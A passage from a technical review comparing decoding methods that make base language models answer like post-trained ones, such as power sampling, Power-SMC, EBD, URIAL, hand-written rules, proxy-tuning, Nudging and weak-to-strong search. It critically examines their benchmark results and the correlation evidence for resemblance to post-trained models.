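where the average and the covariance are over answers drawn from the power distribution. Quality therefore improves only if likelier answers also tend to be better. To test this, Tomihari and Sato gave Math500 answers artificial quality scores with different correlations to the log-probability, and the change under power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. They also tried a network with random weights. Power sampling raised the likelihood of its outputs, but accuracy stayed at zero.

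The same formula applies to EBD, with β in place of α and the reward model's score in place of the log-probability. So a reward model is most useful where the base model's likelihood is a poor guide to quality. The likelihood seems to be a good guide for Qwen models on mathematics, where they already attempt an answer almost every time. It should be a much worse guide when the most likely output is another exam question instead of an answer.

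Even on mathematics, sharpening can make a majority vote worse. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared voting on eight ordinary samples per question with voting on eight power samples, across three models and three benchmarks. Power sampling lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. For example, if three correct solutions each have a probability of 15% and one wrong solution has 25%, the correct answer wins a vote by 45 to 25. Power sampling at α = 4 gives the wrong solution more than twice the weight of the three correct ones combined, so the wrong answer wins.

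The same paper shows that a fixed α changes the distribution far more for some prompts than for others, because the gaps in log-probability between answers vary by prompt. EBD standardises its scores to deal with a similar problem.

### Faster samplers for the same target

The original sampler is slow because each rewrite has to finish before the next can begin. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid rewriting. They show that under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is proportional to

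p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ(token) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow. Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ. To estimate it, the decoder takes eight candidates, has the base model write eight continuations of each, and averages p(continuation)^(α − 1). It then applies a correction for the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.8% on Math500, 75.6% on HumanEval and 34.9% on GPQA. It cut the original sampler's time per question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500, and from 4.1 minutes to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B. Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting, a simpler method that takes the most common answer from 16 samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on Math500 with majority voting, compared with 75.8% with their sampler and 78.5% after GRPO. Majority voting needs no reward either,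 but it works only when answers are short enough to compare.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many candidate answers in parallel. It draws each token at temperature 1/α and multiplies the candidate's weight by c, the measure of predictability in the original sampler's acceptance rule. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the decoder copies those and discards others. At the end, it picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among methods that don't look ahead, temperature 1/α keeps the weights as steady as possible at each step.

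Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as direct decoding for Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, compared with 28.3 times for the original sampler. It scored 71.5% on Math500, 84.8% on GSM8K, 33.3% on GPQA and 78.1% on HumanEval, compared with 70.6%, 84.5%, 31.8% and 76.2% for the original sampler. Another variant, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), keeps the rewriting but concentrates it at positions where the next token is uncertain.

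These papers are weaker confirmation of the original results than they appear. Both papers report Math500 scores for the two Qwen2.5 models with direct decoding, low temperature and the original sampler. These scores match those in *Reasoning with Sampling* to the last digit, so they probably aren't new measurements. Tomihari and Sato did rerun the original sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 71.4% on Math500, compared with 74.8% in the original.

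The baselines also vary between studies. Direct decoding with Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval in experiments by Azizi and colleagues but 32.9% in the original paper, where even power sampling reached only 62.2%. Differences in prompts or code extraction could easily explain this gap, which is larger than the gain from power sampling in the original paper.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

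Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these three samplers gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They argue that the samplers instead search for likely text, and that this search produces the gains.

The most direct evidence concerns Power-SMC. With 64 candidates at α = 4, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates still contributed meaningfully. By the end, all the surviving candidates descended from six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 also barely changed the outputs' likelihoods, although it changes the target distribution a great deal.

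The criticism of Ji and colleagues' rollout method rests on an argument rather than an experiment. The probability of a long continuation varies so much between samples that the largest value dominates the average, so the decoder effectively picks the candidate with the single most likely continuation.

Talwar and colleagues ran the original sampler in chains of 400 steps and found that the chains stalled in regions of high likelihood as α rose. They conclude that the sampler accepts almost any proposal with a higher likelihood, and that the correction for how the decoder made the proposal hardly matters. That conclusion fits proposals generated at temperature 1, but at temperature 1/α, which the original paper uses, the correction cancels the difference in likelihood and leaves only the products of c. These products can still differ enormously between two long endings, so the sampler may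 well behave like a search, though more for predictable text than for high total likelihood.

Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with simple selection to test whether the target matters. Best-of-N here draws answers at temperature 0.25 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token, without using a reward model. Best-of-N with resampling generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. Each cell gives the Math500 score and then the GPQA score, in percent.

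| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

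On Math500, Power-SMC improved the base model by 31.6 points. The lower temperature improved it by 24.1 points and best-of-N with resampling by 31.0, and neither method needs the power distribution. On GPQA, no method improved the base model by more than 3.6 points, or about seven questions.

Tomihari and Sato found much the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Choosing the most likely of four low-temperature answers, again by the average per token, scored 75.6% on Math500. A single answer from the original power sampler scored 71.4% and used roughly twice as many tokens as the four together. Selection by likelihood therefore seems to give most of the benefit with fewer tokens, at least for mathematics.

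The accuracy tests by Talwar and colleagues cover only Power-SMC, so they don't show that selection matches the other two samplers.

### Training a model to match the target

Power-RLOO, the last row of the table, is a training method that Talwar and colleagues built to approximate the power distribution more closely. It uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the base model's log-probability as the reward. The exact solution to this objective is the power distribution. They trained a small set of added weights in stages, raising α from 1.5 to 4.

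For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored highest on both benchmarks. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it scored below Power-SMC on Math500. Talwar and colleagues' table shows Power-RLOO beating best-of-N on GPQA for both models, although they write the opposite.

For the base model, training collapsed towards very short, useless answers, so there is no score to report. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Figures from two other papers support this explanation. Tomihari and Sato found an average log-probability of −0.077 per token for power-sampled Math500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Karan and Du found that such answers average 679 tokens. At those averages, a typical answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

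Suppose the base model also gives an empty answer once in a million attempts. At α = 4, the empty answer has a weight of 10⁻²⁴. If no full solution were more likely than the typical one, all full solutions would have a combined weight of at most about 10⁻⁶⁸. An exact sampler would then return the empty answer practically every time. Instruction-tuned models are less prone to this because they have learned how long an answer should be.

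The original sampler avoids the collapse, and models can learn from its outputs without collapsing. Tomihari and Sato trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on power-sampled solutions to 500 problems, and the trained model scored 72.2% on Math500 at temperature 0.25. The contrast fits the view that the sampler works partly because it stays away from its nominal target distribution.

### Implications for reward-guided samplers

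EBD has a similar convergence problem, since it starts from the best of four drafts and takes only 12 steps. Its good scores therefore don't show that the reward-tilted distribution is a good target, and a longer run could in principle score worse. The collapse to short answers is less of a danger, because EBD's target leaves the base model's probability at a power of 1 and so adds no preference for short text unless the reward model has one.

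The experiments by Talwar and colleagues suggest comparing EBD with a simpler decoder that generates several drafts, keeps those with the highest reward, rewrites their endings and repeats, with no β or acceptance probability. If the simpler decoder matched EBD using the same amount of computation, the Metropolis–Hastings step would contribute little. The experiments don't settle this, because they include no external reward or open-ended task and measure accuracy for only one base model.

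Some evidence suggests that a reward helps even on checkable tasks. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) combines a reward with a parallel sampler like Power-SMC and reports better results than all three likelihood-only samplers on three 7-billion-parameter models. However, its reward signals are task-specific, so they may be much more reliable than a general reward model that also has to score letters and stories.

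### Reinforcement learning and sharpening

Power sampling grew out of a debate, summarised by Tomihari and Sato, over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes solutions they could already produce more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that training on automatically checked answers often raises pass@k for small k but can lower it below the base model's for large k, which suggests that the training mostly sharpens the base model's distribution. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found in the same year that models trained for longer can beat the base model even with many attempts.

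Power sampling results fit the sharpening view for short training runs on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500, Karan and Du found that power sampling beat GRPO whenever more than one attempt per question was allowed, and matched direct decoding when many were. GRPO also makes answers more uniform. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 problems and found that 83.3% were duplicates after GRPO, compared with 62.5% for their sampler. But nearly matching one training run with a sampler doesn't show what longer training would achieve, so it doesn't rebut Liu's result.

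The debate also doesn't cover the part of post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests. If that part only sharpened the base model's distribution, power sampling should have raised MT-Bench and WritingBench scores, but in the rerun by Wang and colleagues it lowered them for every base model. Unless unsuitable settings caused those losses, the base model's most likely outputs are not the ones judges prefer, and the decoder needs another source of information about what makes a good answer.

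## Prompts, written rules and small tuned models as alternatives

Besides a reward model, a decoder can get information about what makes a good answer from examples in the prompt, hand-written rules or a small post-trained model. Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, and most need much less compute than EBD.

### A fixed prompt with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt placed before every question. It starts with general instructions adapted from those for Llama-2-chat, Meta's post-trained model, followed by three example questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are polite and detailed, use numbered lists where these fit, and end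 with a short summary. The answer about torture explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice.

The prompt relies on the base model's tendency to continue text. After three questions with helpful answers, the most likely continuation of a fourth question is another helpful answer. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so the decoder can process it once and reuse the result.

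Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful ones. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple question template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL. The post-trained version of Llama-2-7B averaged 4.47. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its official post-trained version scored 4.44. With a different set of three examples in the same style, Mistral-7B scored 4.64.

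URIAL runs without a tuned model, but its design drew on post-trained ones. Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and chose some of the phrasing after comparing base and post-trained models token by token. Since GPT-4 also graded most of the results, some of the gain may come from GPT-4 giving that style higher scores. Human preferences between pairs of answers agreed with the automated ones 87.8% of the time, which reduces this concern. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning.

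### The retest on MT-Bench

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared URIAL with post-trained models on MT-Bench, using more base models. The table shows average scores out of 10. They report a score without examples for only two of these models.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
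| Llama-2-70B | – | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | – | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.10 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL nearly matched post-training for the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also used, but fell about two points short for the Llama 3 models and GPT-4. Much of the gap comes from follow-up questions. Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, while its post-trained version scored 8.29 and 7.42. The URIAL examples contain no follow-ups, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 6.13 to 6.87.

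The sampling settings mattered almost as much as the examples. URIAL uses greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with these settings and no examples, and 7.00 with URIAL. Temperature had the largest effect on the base model. Even with URIAL, its answers were clearly worse when sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The post-trained model scored about the same at every setting.

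The EBD experiments also used temperature 1. EBD raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 3.0 to 3.7, well below the 5.75 in the table for URIAL. It raised Mistral-7B-v0.3's score from 2.9 to 4.2, while the slightly older v0.2 scored 6.10 with URIAL's sampling settings and no examples. The scores come from separate experiments and possibly different judges, so the exact differences are unreliable. They still suggest that better sampling settings, which add almost no computation, could improve these two models more than EBD did.

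EBD could use these improvements too by sampling at a lower temperature throughout and including the URIAL examples in its prompt. Both changes should give it more usable drafts to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the examples to find out what makes them useful to the base model. On the first turn, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with the full examples, 6.94 with the answers alone and 5.90 with the questions alone. When each answer followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04. With six mismatched examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.13. The model seems to need examples of good answers, but not of how to match an answer to a question.

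Scores rose with more good examples but levelled off after 10 to 30. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave similar first-turn scores when the examples were high-quality, but much better second-turn scores.

### Three hand-written rules

If base models can already match answers to questions, a crude push towards answering might be enough. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by adjusting the token probabilities of Llama-2-7B with three rules:

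- **Stopping:** the score of the end token rises steadily as the answer gets longer.
- **Fixed changes:** 15 tokens become more or less likely at every step. For example, the rule penalises "I", "We" and "Should", which the base model often used to start mistaken refusals.
- **Variety:** every token already in the answer gets a penalty.

If r(token) is the sum of the scores from these rules, the decoder samples in proportion to

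p(token | text so far) × exp(r(token))

This has the same form as token-level reward guidance, with simple arithmetic in place of a reward model. The extra computation is negligible.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the base model, with and without the rules, to Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 1,030 instructions and responses. A judge chose the better answer to each AlpacaEval prompt, and the win rates were adjusted for length. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 24.4% with the rules. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the variety rule and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The stopping rule matters most, probably because it cuts off extra text that judges penalise.

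These win rates can't be compared directly with EBD's AlpacaEval scores, which probably used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference. A win rate of 24.4% against a lightly tuned model is also far below parity. Hewitt and colleagues printed three answers without selecting the best, and judged only one to be really good.

The rules contain no learned preferences, but the researchers adjusted them by hand on a separate set of prompts. They chose what to penalise by looking at how base models fail, so the rules may need changes for a model that fails in different ways. The experiment covers only Llama-2-7B.

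Another test in the same paper helps explain why such simple rules work. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Base models can therefore rank answers sensibly while giving all of them a low probability. Rules that make non-answers less likely can lead the models to produce some of these answers.

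### A small tuned model as a reward

A small post-trained model can provide more detailed guidance than written rules. Comparing it with its untuned version shows which words post-training made more or less likely, and a decoder can apply the same changes to a larger base model's word probabilities.

This comparison works as a reward because of the formula for the reward-tilted distribution. Suppose post-training turned a small untuned model into exactly

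p_tuned(y | x) = p_untuned(y | x) × exp(β × S(y)) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

S(y) = (1/β) × [log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_untuned(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The difference between the two log-probabilities therefore acts as an implicit reward.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, from January 2024, introduced the version known as proxy-tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) used Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-7B to steer Llama 2 base models of other sizes. At each step, the decoder samples in proportion to

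p_large(token) × [p_tuned(token) / p_untuned(token)]^w

with w = 1. Emulated fine-tuning, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed in October 2023, uses the same formula but allows other values of w.

For example, suppose a large base model gives "The" a probability of 0.20 as the first word of an answer and "Question" a probability of 0.80. The small untuned model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, and tuning changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. Tuning multiplied the probability of "The" by 9.5 and that of "Question" by about 0.06. Applying these factors to the large model and rescaling raises its probability of "The" from 20% to about 98%.

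If the large model and the small untuned model had identical probabilities, the formula would reproduce the small tuned model. The method is useful because they differ, and it is meant to combine the large model's knowledge with the small model's training. Like other token-level methods, though, it chooses one token at a time, so when the models differ it generally doesn't give the exact reward-tilted distribution over complete answers.

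One advantage of the implicit reward over an ordinary reward model is that the decoder can use it to score unfinished text, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. In theory, the running total reflects the final reward the small tuned model would be expected to reach from that point. It may be less accurate here because a different model finishes the answer.

### Nudging

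*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) proposed a simpler method that uses a small tuned model without its untuned version. The large base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then writes one word and the base model continues. At each of these points, the small model also generates a few tokens ahead, and if its answer ends within them, the decoder adds that ending and stops.

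The method relies on base models being less certain where they disagree with post-trained ones. These disagreements often come at the start of an answer or a new step, so a few words can change what follows. In one example, Llama-2-70B on its own gave a wrong answer to a word problem without showing any working. When the guide supplied "Sure," at the start and "So, let's" later, the base model worked through the steps and reached the right answer.

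Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The table shows average scores in percent, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Family (large, small) | Large base model | Small tuned model | Nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70, 7) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27, 2) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7, 1) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

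Nudging beat both of the models it combined in every family, and beat the large tuned model in two of them. The small tuned model's own score is an important baseline. For Gemma-2, Nudging scored 57.9 points higher than the large base model, but the small tuned model alone scored 43.3 points higher than the large base model.

The large base models' scores also reflect many failures to answer. Gemma-2-27B scored 7.6% on questions about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, where guessing should give about 50%. The tuned version scored only 11.3%, because it tended to say that the chance of tails was 50%. Nudging scored 42.7%, still below guessing.

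In a smaller comparison with 200 questions per benchmark, Nudging averaged 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0% for the three families, against 53.2%, 61.2% and 36.3% for proxy-tuning. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results, which may slightly favour Nudging. Nudging was also 18.6 times faster than proxy-tuning on 100 word problems, but both ran through an API without caching, so the gap may be smaller in an efficient implementation. Fei and colleagues estimate that, with caching, Nudging takes about 15% longer than the base model alone.

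Nudging would be a natural comparison for EBD. The smallest post-trained Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, the same as the smallest reward model in the EBD experiments, and it could guide a larger Qwen base model with a small fraction of the compute EBD uses.

### Searching for text the small model prefers

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward to select text instead of changing token probabilities. The decoder keeps several unfinished answers at once, and the large model writes several continuations of each, a few tokens long. The decoder keeps the continuations with the highest implicit reward and repeats the process until the answers are complete, then returns the highest-scoring one. If it kept only one answer and ran every continuation to the end, this would be best-of-N.

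The search needs only text from the large model, not its token probabilities. The large model can therefore use a different vocabulary from the small ones, or be available only through an API. Like EBD, the search reuses promising beginnings, but it can discard bad ones before they become complete answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested raw base models, but only on writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. Two versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, one tuned further on preferences, guided models as large as Llama-3-8B. A separate reward model, which had also generated the preference data for tuning GPT-2, scored the results. Llama-2-7B's summaries scored 0.65 when sampled once and 1.65 when the search kept eight unfinished summaries and generated two continuations of each. On this task, the search also beat choosing between 16 complete summaries by the same implicit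 reward, which takes a similar amount of generation.

On AlpacaEval, Zhou and colleagues steered models already tuned to follow instructions. With a guide that scored about 10%, the search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The "untuned" model in each guiding pair had also learned from demonstrations, so the implicit reward mostly captured which of two answers people prefer. These results don't show whether it could make a base model answer at all.

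### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Proxy-tuning originally required all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by generating text byte by byte. It steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, one tuned and one untuned. The combination consistently beat both the base model and the small tuned model. This is evidence that the approach still works with a more recent base model and with small models from a different developer.

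Other recent work uses these methods for different purposes. *DoubtLess* (2026) cuts the length of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 31%, using the difference between two sets of scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, one favouring brief text and the other verbose text. The small model adds about 4% to the computation at each step, but the average time per problem fell by 24% because the reasoning was shorter. Applying adjustments of the same size to random tokens changed the length by only 1%, which shows that the small model's guidance caused the effect. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests whether Nudging stops models from inventing software packages.

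*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, applies the implicit reward to the tuned model itself. It starts with a model that has learned from demonstrations and a version trained further on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. At each step, the decoder considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the DPO model's most likely token, and picks the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. Without the probability threshold, it could pick a very unlikely token just because DPO had raised its tiny probability several times over.

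For OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new method's answers to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons, and to the better of two sampled answers (best-of-2) in 64.6%. Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 human judgements on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. People preferred the new method to best-of-2 in 73.5% of comparisons, close to GPT-4's 75%. They preferred it to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 58.7%, while GPT-4 did so in 76%. With so few human judgements, 58.7% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

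The method gives mixed results on models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly against a separate reward model. It also needs a model that has already gone through most of post-training, so it can improve an assistant but can't replace that training.

### Requirements and missing comparisons

In their main results, Wang and colleagues don't compare EBD with any of these methods or with best-of-N using the same reward model. Their only baselines are direct decoding and power sampling. The results show that EBD improves base models, but not that a reward model is worth using when a prompt or a small tuned model is available.

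EBD has some practical advantages. It doesn't need a small model that can already act as an assistant, and users can change what it favours by swapping the reward model. It also works without token probabilities, whereas Pan and colleagues point out that many decoding-time methods need access to a model's internals. The table compares what each method requires and the kind of model researchers tested it on.

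| Method | What must already exist | Token probabilities from the large model? | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Three example answers in an assistant's style | No | About 1,000 prompt tokens, reusable | Raw base models |
| Written rules | Hand-adjusted rules | Yes | Negligible | Raw Llama-2-7B |
| Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning | Small tuned model and its untuned version | Yes | Two small-model passes per token | Raw base models |
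| Nudging | Small tuned model | Yes, for the most likely token | About 15% more time with caching | Raw base models |
| Weak-to-strong search | Small tuned model and its untuned version | No | Several continuations at each stage, plus scoring | Raw base models for reviews and summaries, tuned models for AlpacaEval |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | DPO model and its version before DPO | Yes | About twice the computation | Tuned models only |
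| EBD | Reward model | No | About 20 to 35 times as long as direct decoding on open-ended tasks | Raw base models, plus two lightly tuned ones |

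## How closely the outputs resemble those of the post-trained model

Wang and colleagues argue that EBD makes base models behave more like their post-trained versions. Higher scores alone don't show this, because the two models may answer different questions correctly. Researchers have measured the resemblance between two models by comparing which questions they get right, which token each would write next, and how many words their answers share. The EBD paper compares only average scores and which questions the models get right.

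### Which questions both models get right

Wang and colleagues marked the answers to 1,000 questions as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between each base model's results and those of its post-trained version. A correlation of 1 means the two models got exactly the same questions right, and 0 means their successes overlapped no more than expected by chance.

| Base model | Direct decoding | EBD |
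|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.112 | 0.307 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.212 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.297 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.349 | 0.512 |
| Average | 0.256 | 0.385 |

The correlation rose for all five models, but the average is still modest. If two models each got half the questions right, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of questions at a correlation of 0.256 and on 69% at 0.385, compared with 50% by chance.

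The table includes Qwen2.5-14B, which Wang and colleagues added as a larger model, but leaves out Qwen3-8B-Base, the model with by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. They therefore report no measure of resemblance for the paper's most striking result. They also don't identify the 1,000 questions. The three checkable benchmarks have only 862 questions in total if GPQA is the 198-question version, so the set probably includes others.

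### A ceiling set by accuracy

A model that is rarely right can't correlate strongly with one that is often right. Let a be the share of questions that the post-trained model gets right, b the share that the base model gets right, and c the share that both get right. The correlation is

r = (c − a × b) / √[a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b)]

The overlap c can't be larger than b. When b is smaller than a, the highest possible correlation is therefore

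r_max = √[b × (1 − a) / (a × (1 − b))]

As an illustration, suppose that the post-trained version of Llama-3-8B gets 30% of the questions right, and that the base model does as well as it did on Math500, with 1.6% right under direct decoding and 4.2% under EBD. The highest possible correlation is then about 0.19 for direct decoding and 0.32 for EBD. Even if the post-trained model also solved every question the base model solved by direct decoding, the correlation could not reach the 0.307 reported for EBD.

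Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.112 would mean that the post-trained model also solved about 70% of the questions the base model got right. If that share had stayed the same while accuracy rose to 4.2%, the correlation would have increased to about 0.18. By this rough estimate, higher accuracy alone could account for more than a third of the reported rise in correlation. The rest would reflect an increase in the share itself, to nearly 100%.

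These numbers depend heavily on the assumed accuracies. If the post-trained model got 50% right, the ceiling under EBD would be 0.21, and the reported 0.307 would be impossible. If the base model's accuracy were closer to its GPQA scores, the ceiling would hardly matter. Readers need both models' accuracies on the same 1,000 questions, which the paper doesn't give.

Selection can also raise the correlation by reducing the randomness of single draws. Suppose the post-trained model always solves the easy half of a test and never the hard half, while the base model solves each easy question 60% of the time and each hard one 20% of the time. A single draw from the base model then gives a correlation of about 0.41. A decoder that always returned the base model's more likely result on each question, right or wrong, would raise this to 1. EBD doesn't work exactly like that, but choosing among drafts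 could have a similar effect.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that accurate models often agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time. A measure called error consistency subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The correlation used for EBD already does this, and neither measure removes the ceiling. In the Llama illustration, error consistency could be at most 0.07 under direct decoding and 0.19 under EBD.

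The same paper recommends counting different wrong answers as disagreement. If the base model picks B and the post-trained model picks C when the answer is D, the correctness correlation counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Comparing the options the two models choose on GPQA would correct this.

A few further checks would show whether EBD makes a base model resemble its own post-trained version in particular. Wang and colleagues could run the post-trained model twice to measure how well it correlates with itself, which is a realistic upper limit for any imitation, and divide each correlation by that limit. They could also compare EBD with another decoder that reaches the same accuracy, such as best-of-N, or correlate each base model with post-trained models from other developers. If EBD made Llama-3-8B resemble a post-trained Qwen model as much as its own post-trained version,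 the rise in correlation would mostly reflect general ability and the fact that the same questions are difficult for different models.

### Scores relative to the post-trained model

The EBD paper's other comparison divides each base model's score by the score of its post-trained version with direct decoding, so 1.0 means the two scores are equal. Direct decoding from the base models stays below 1.0, while EBD closes much of the gap and sometimes reaches or exceeds 1.0.

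EBD uses much more computation than the post-trained model because it generates about ten times as much text per prompt. Also giving the post-trained model more computation can widen the gap between their scores. With EBD, Qwen2.5-7B's Math500 score is about 0.99 times what its post-trained version gets from one greedy answer. The ratio drops to 0.94 when the post-trained version instead chooses the likeliest of several answers, as in the experiments by Talwar and colleagues. The scores come from separate experiments, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

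The unequal comparison is still useful to someone who has only a base model, because it shows how much extra sampling can improve the outputs. Testing whether decoding can replace post-training would require running EBD on both models with the same reward model and settings. Wang and colleagues ran EBD on two lightly fine-tuned Llama models, but report no such results for the official post-trained versions.

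In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained by reinforcement learning, measuring pass@k with 1 to 16 samples per question. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, they tried 24 sampling methods, giving both models the same method and number of samples. The base model did worse than the trained model with all 24 methods at 1, 2 and 4 samples. It matched or beat the trained model with two methods at 8 samples and with 13 at 16 samples.

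They then let the number of samples differ, and fitted a rule for how many the base model needs to match the trained one:

N_base ≈ α × N_RL^γ

Here α and γ are fitted constants. On Math500, γ was below 1, so the base model's relative disadvantage shrank as both models drew more samples. On GPQA and an instruction-following test, γ was close to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicted the trained model's pass rates with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

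Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the measured gain from this kind of training is in sampling efficiency. They claim only that the models behave similarly, and warn against treating this as evidence that the models are equivalent internally. Matching pass rates are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than the correctness correlation. Some matches will be accidental when there are many decoders to choose from, so they looked for a simple rule that held across sample sizes.

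### Agreement on the next token

In 2023, Lin and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, token by token. They had a post-trained model write an answer by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

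Across 1,000 requests, the base version of Llama-2-7B ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted in all three pairs. Many of the shifted tokens set the style of the answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or began a refusal or warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were mostly unshifted, including "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's size in one answer.

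The differences were largest at the start of answers and shrank later. This helps explain why a well-written prompt like URIAL can work, since a base model given a suitable beginning often continues much as the post-trained model would.

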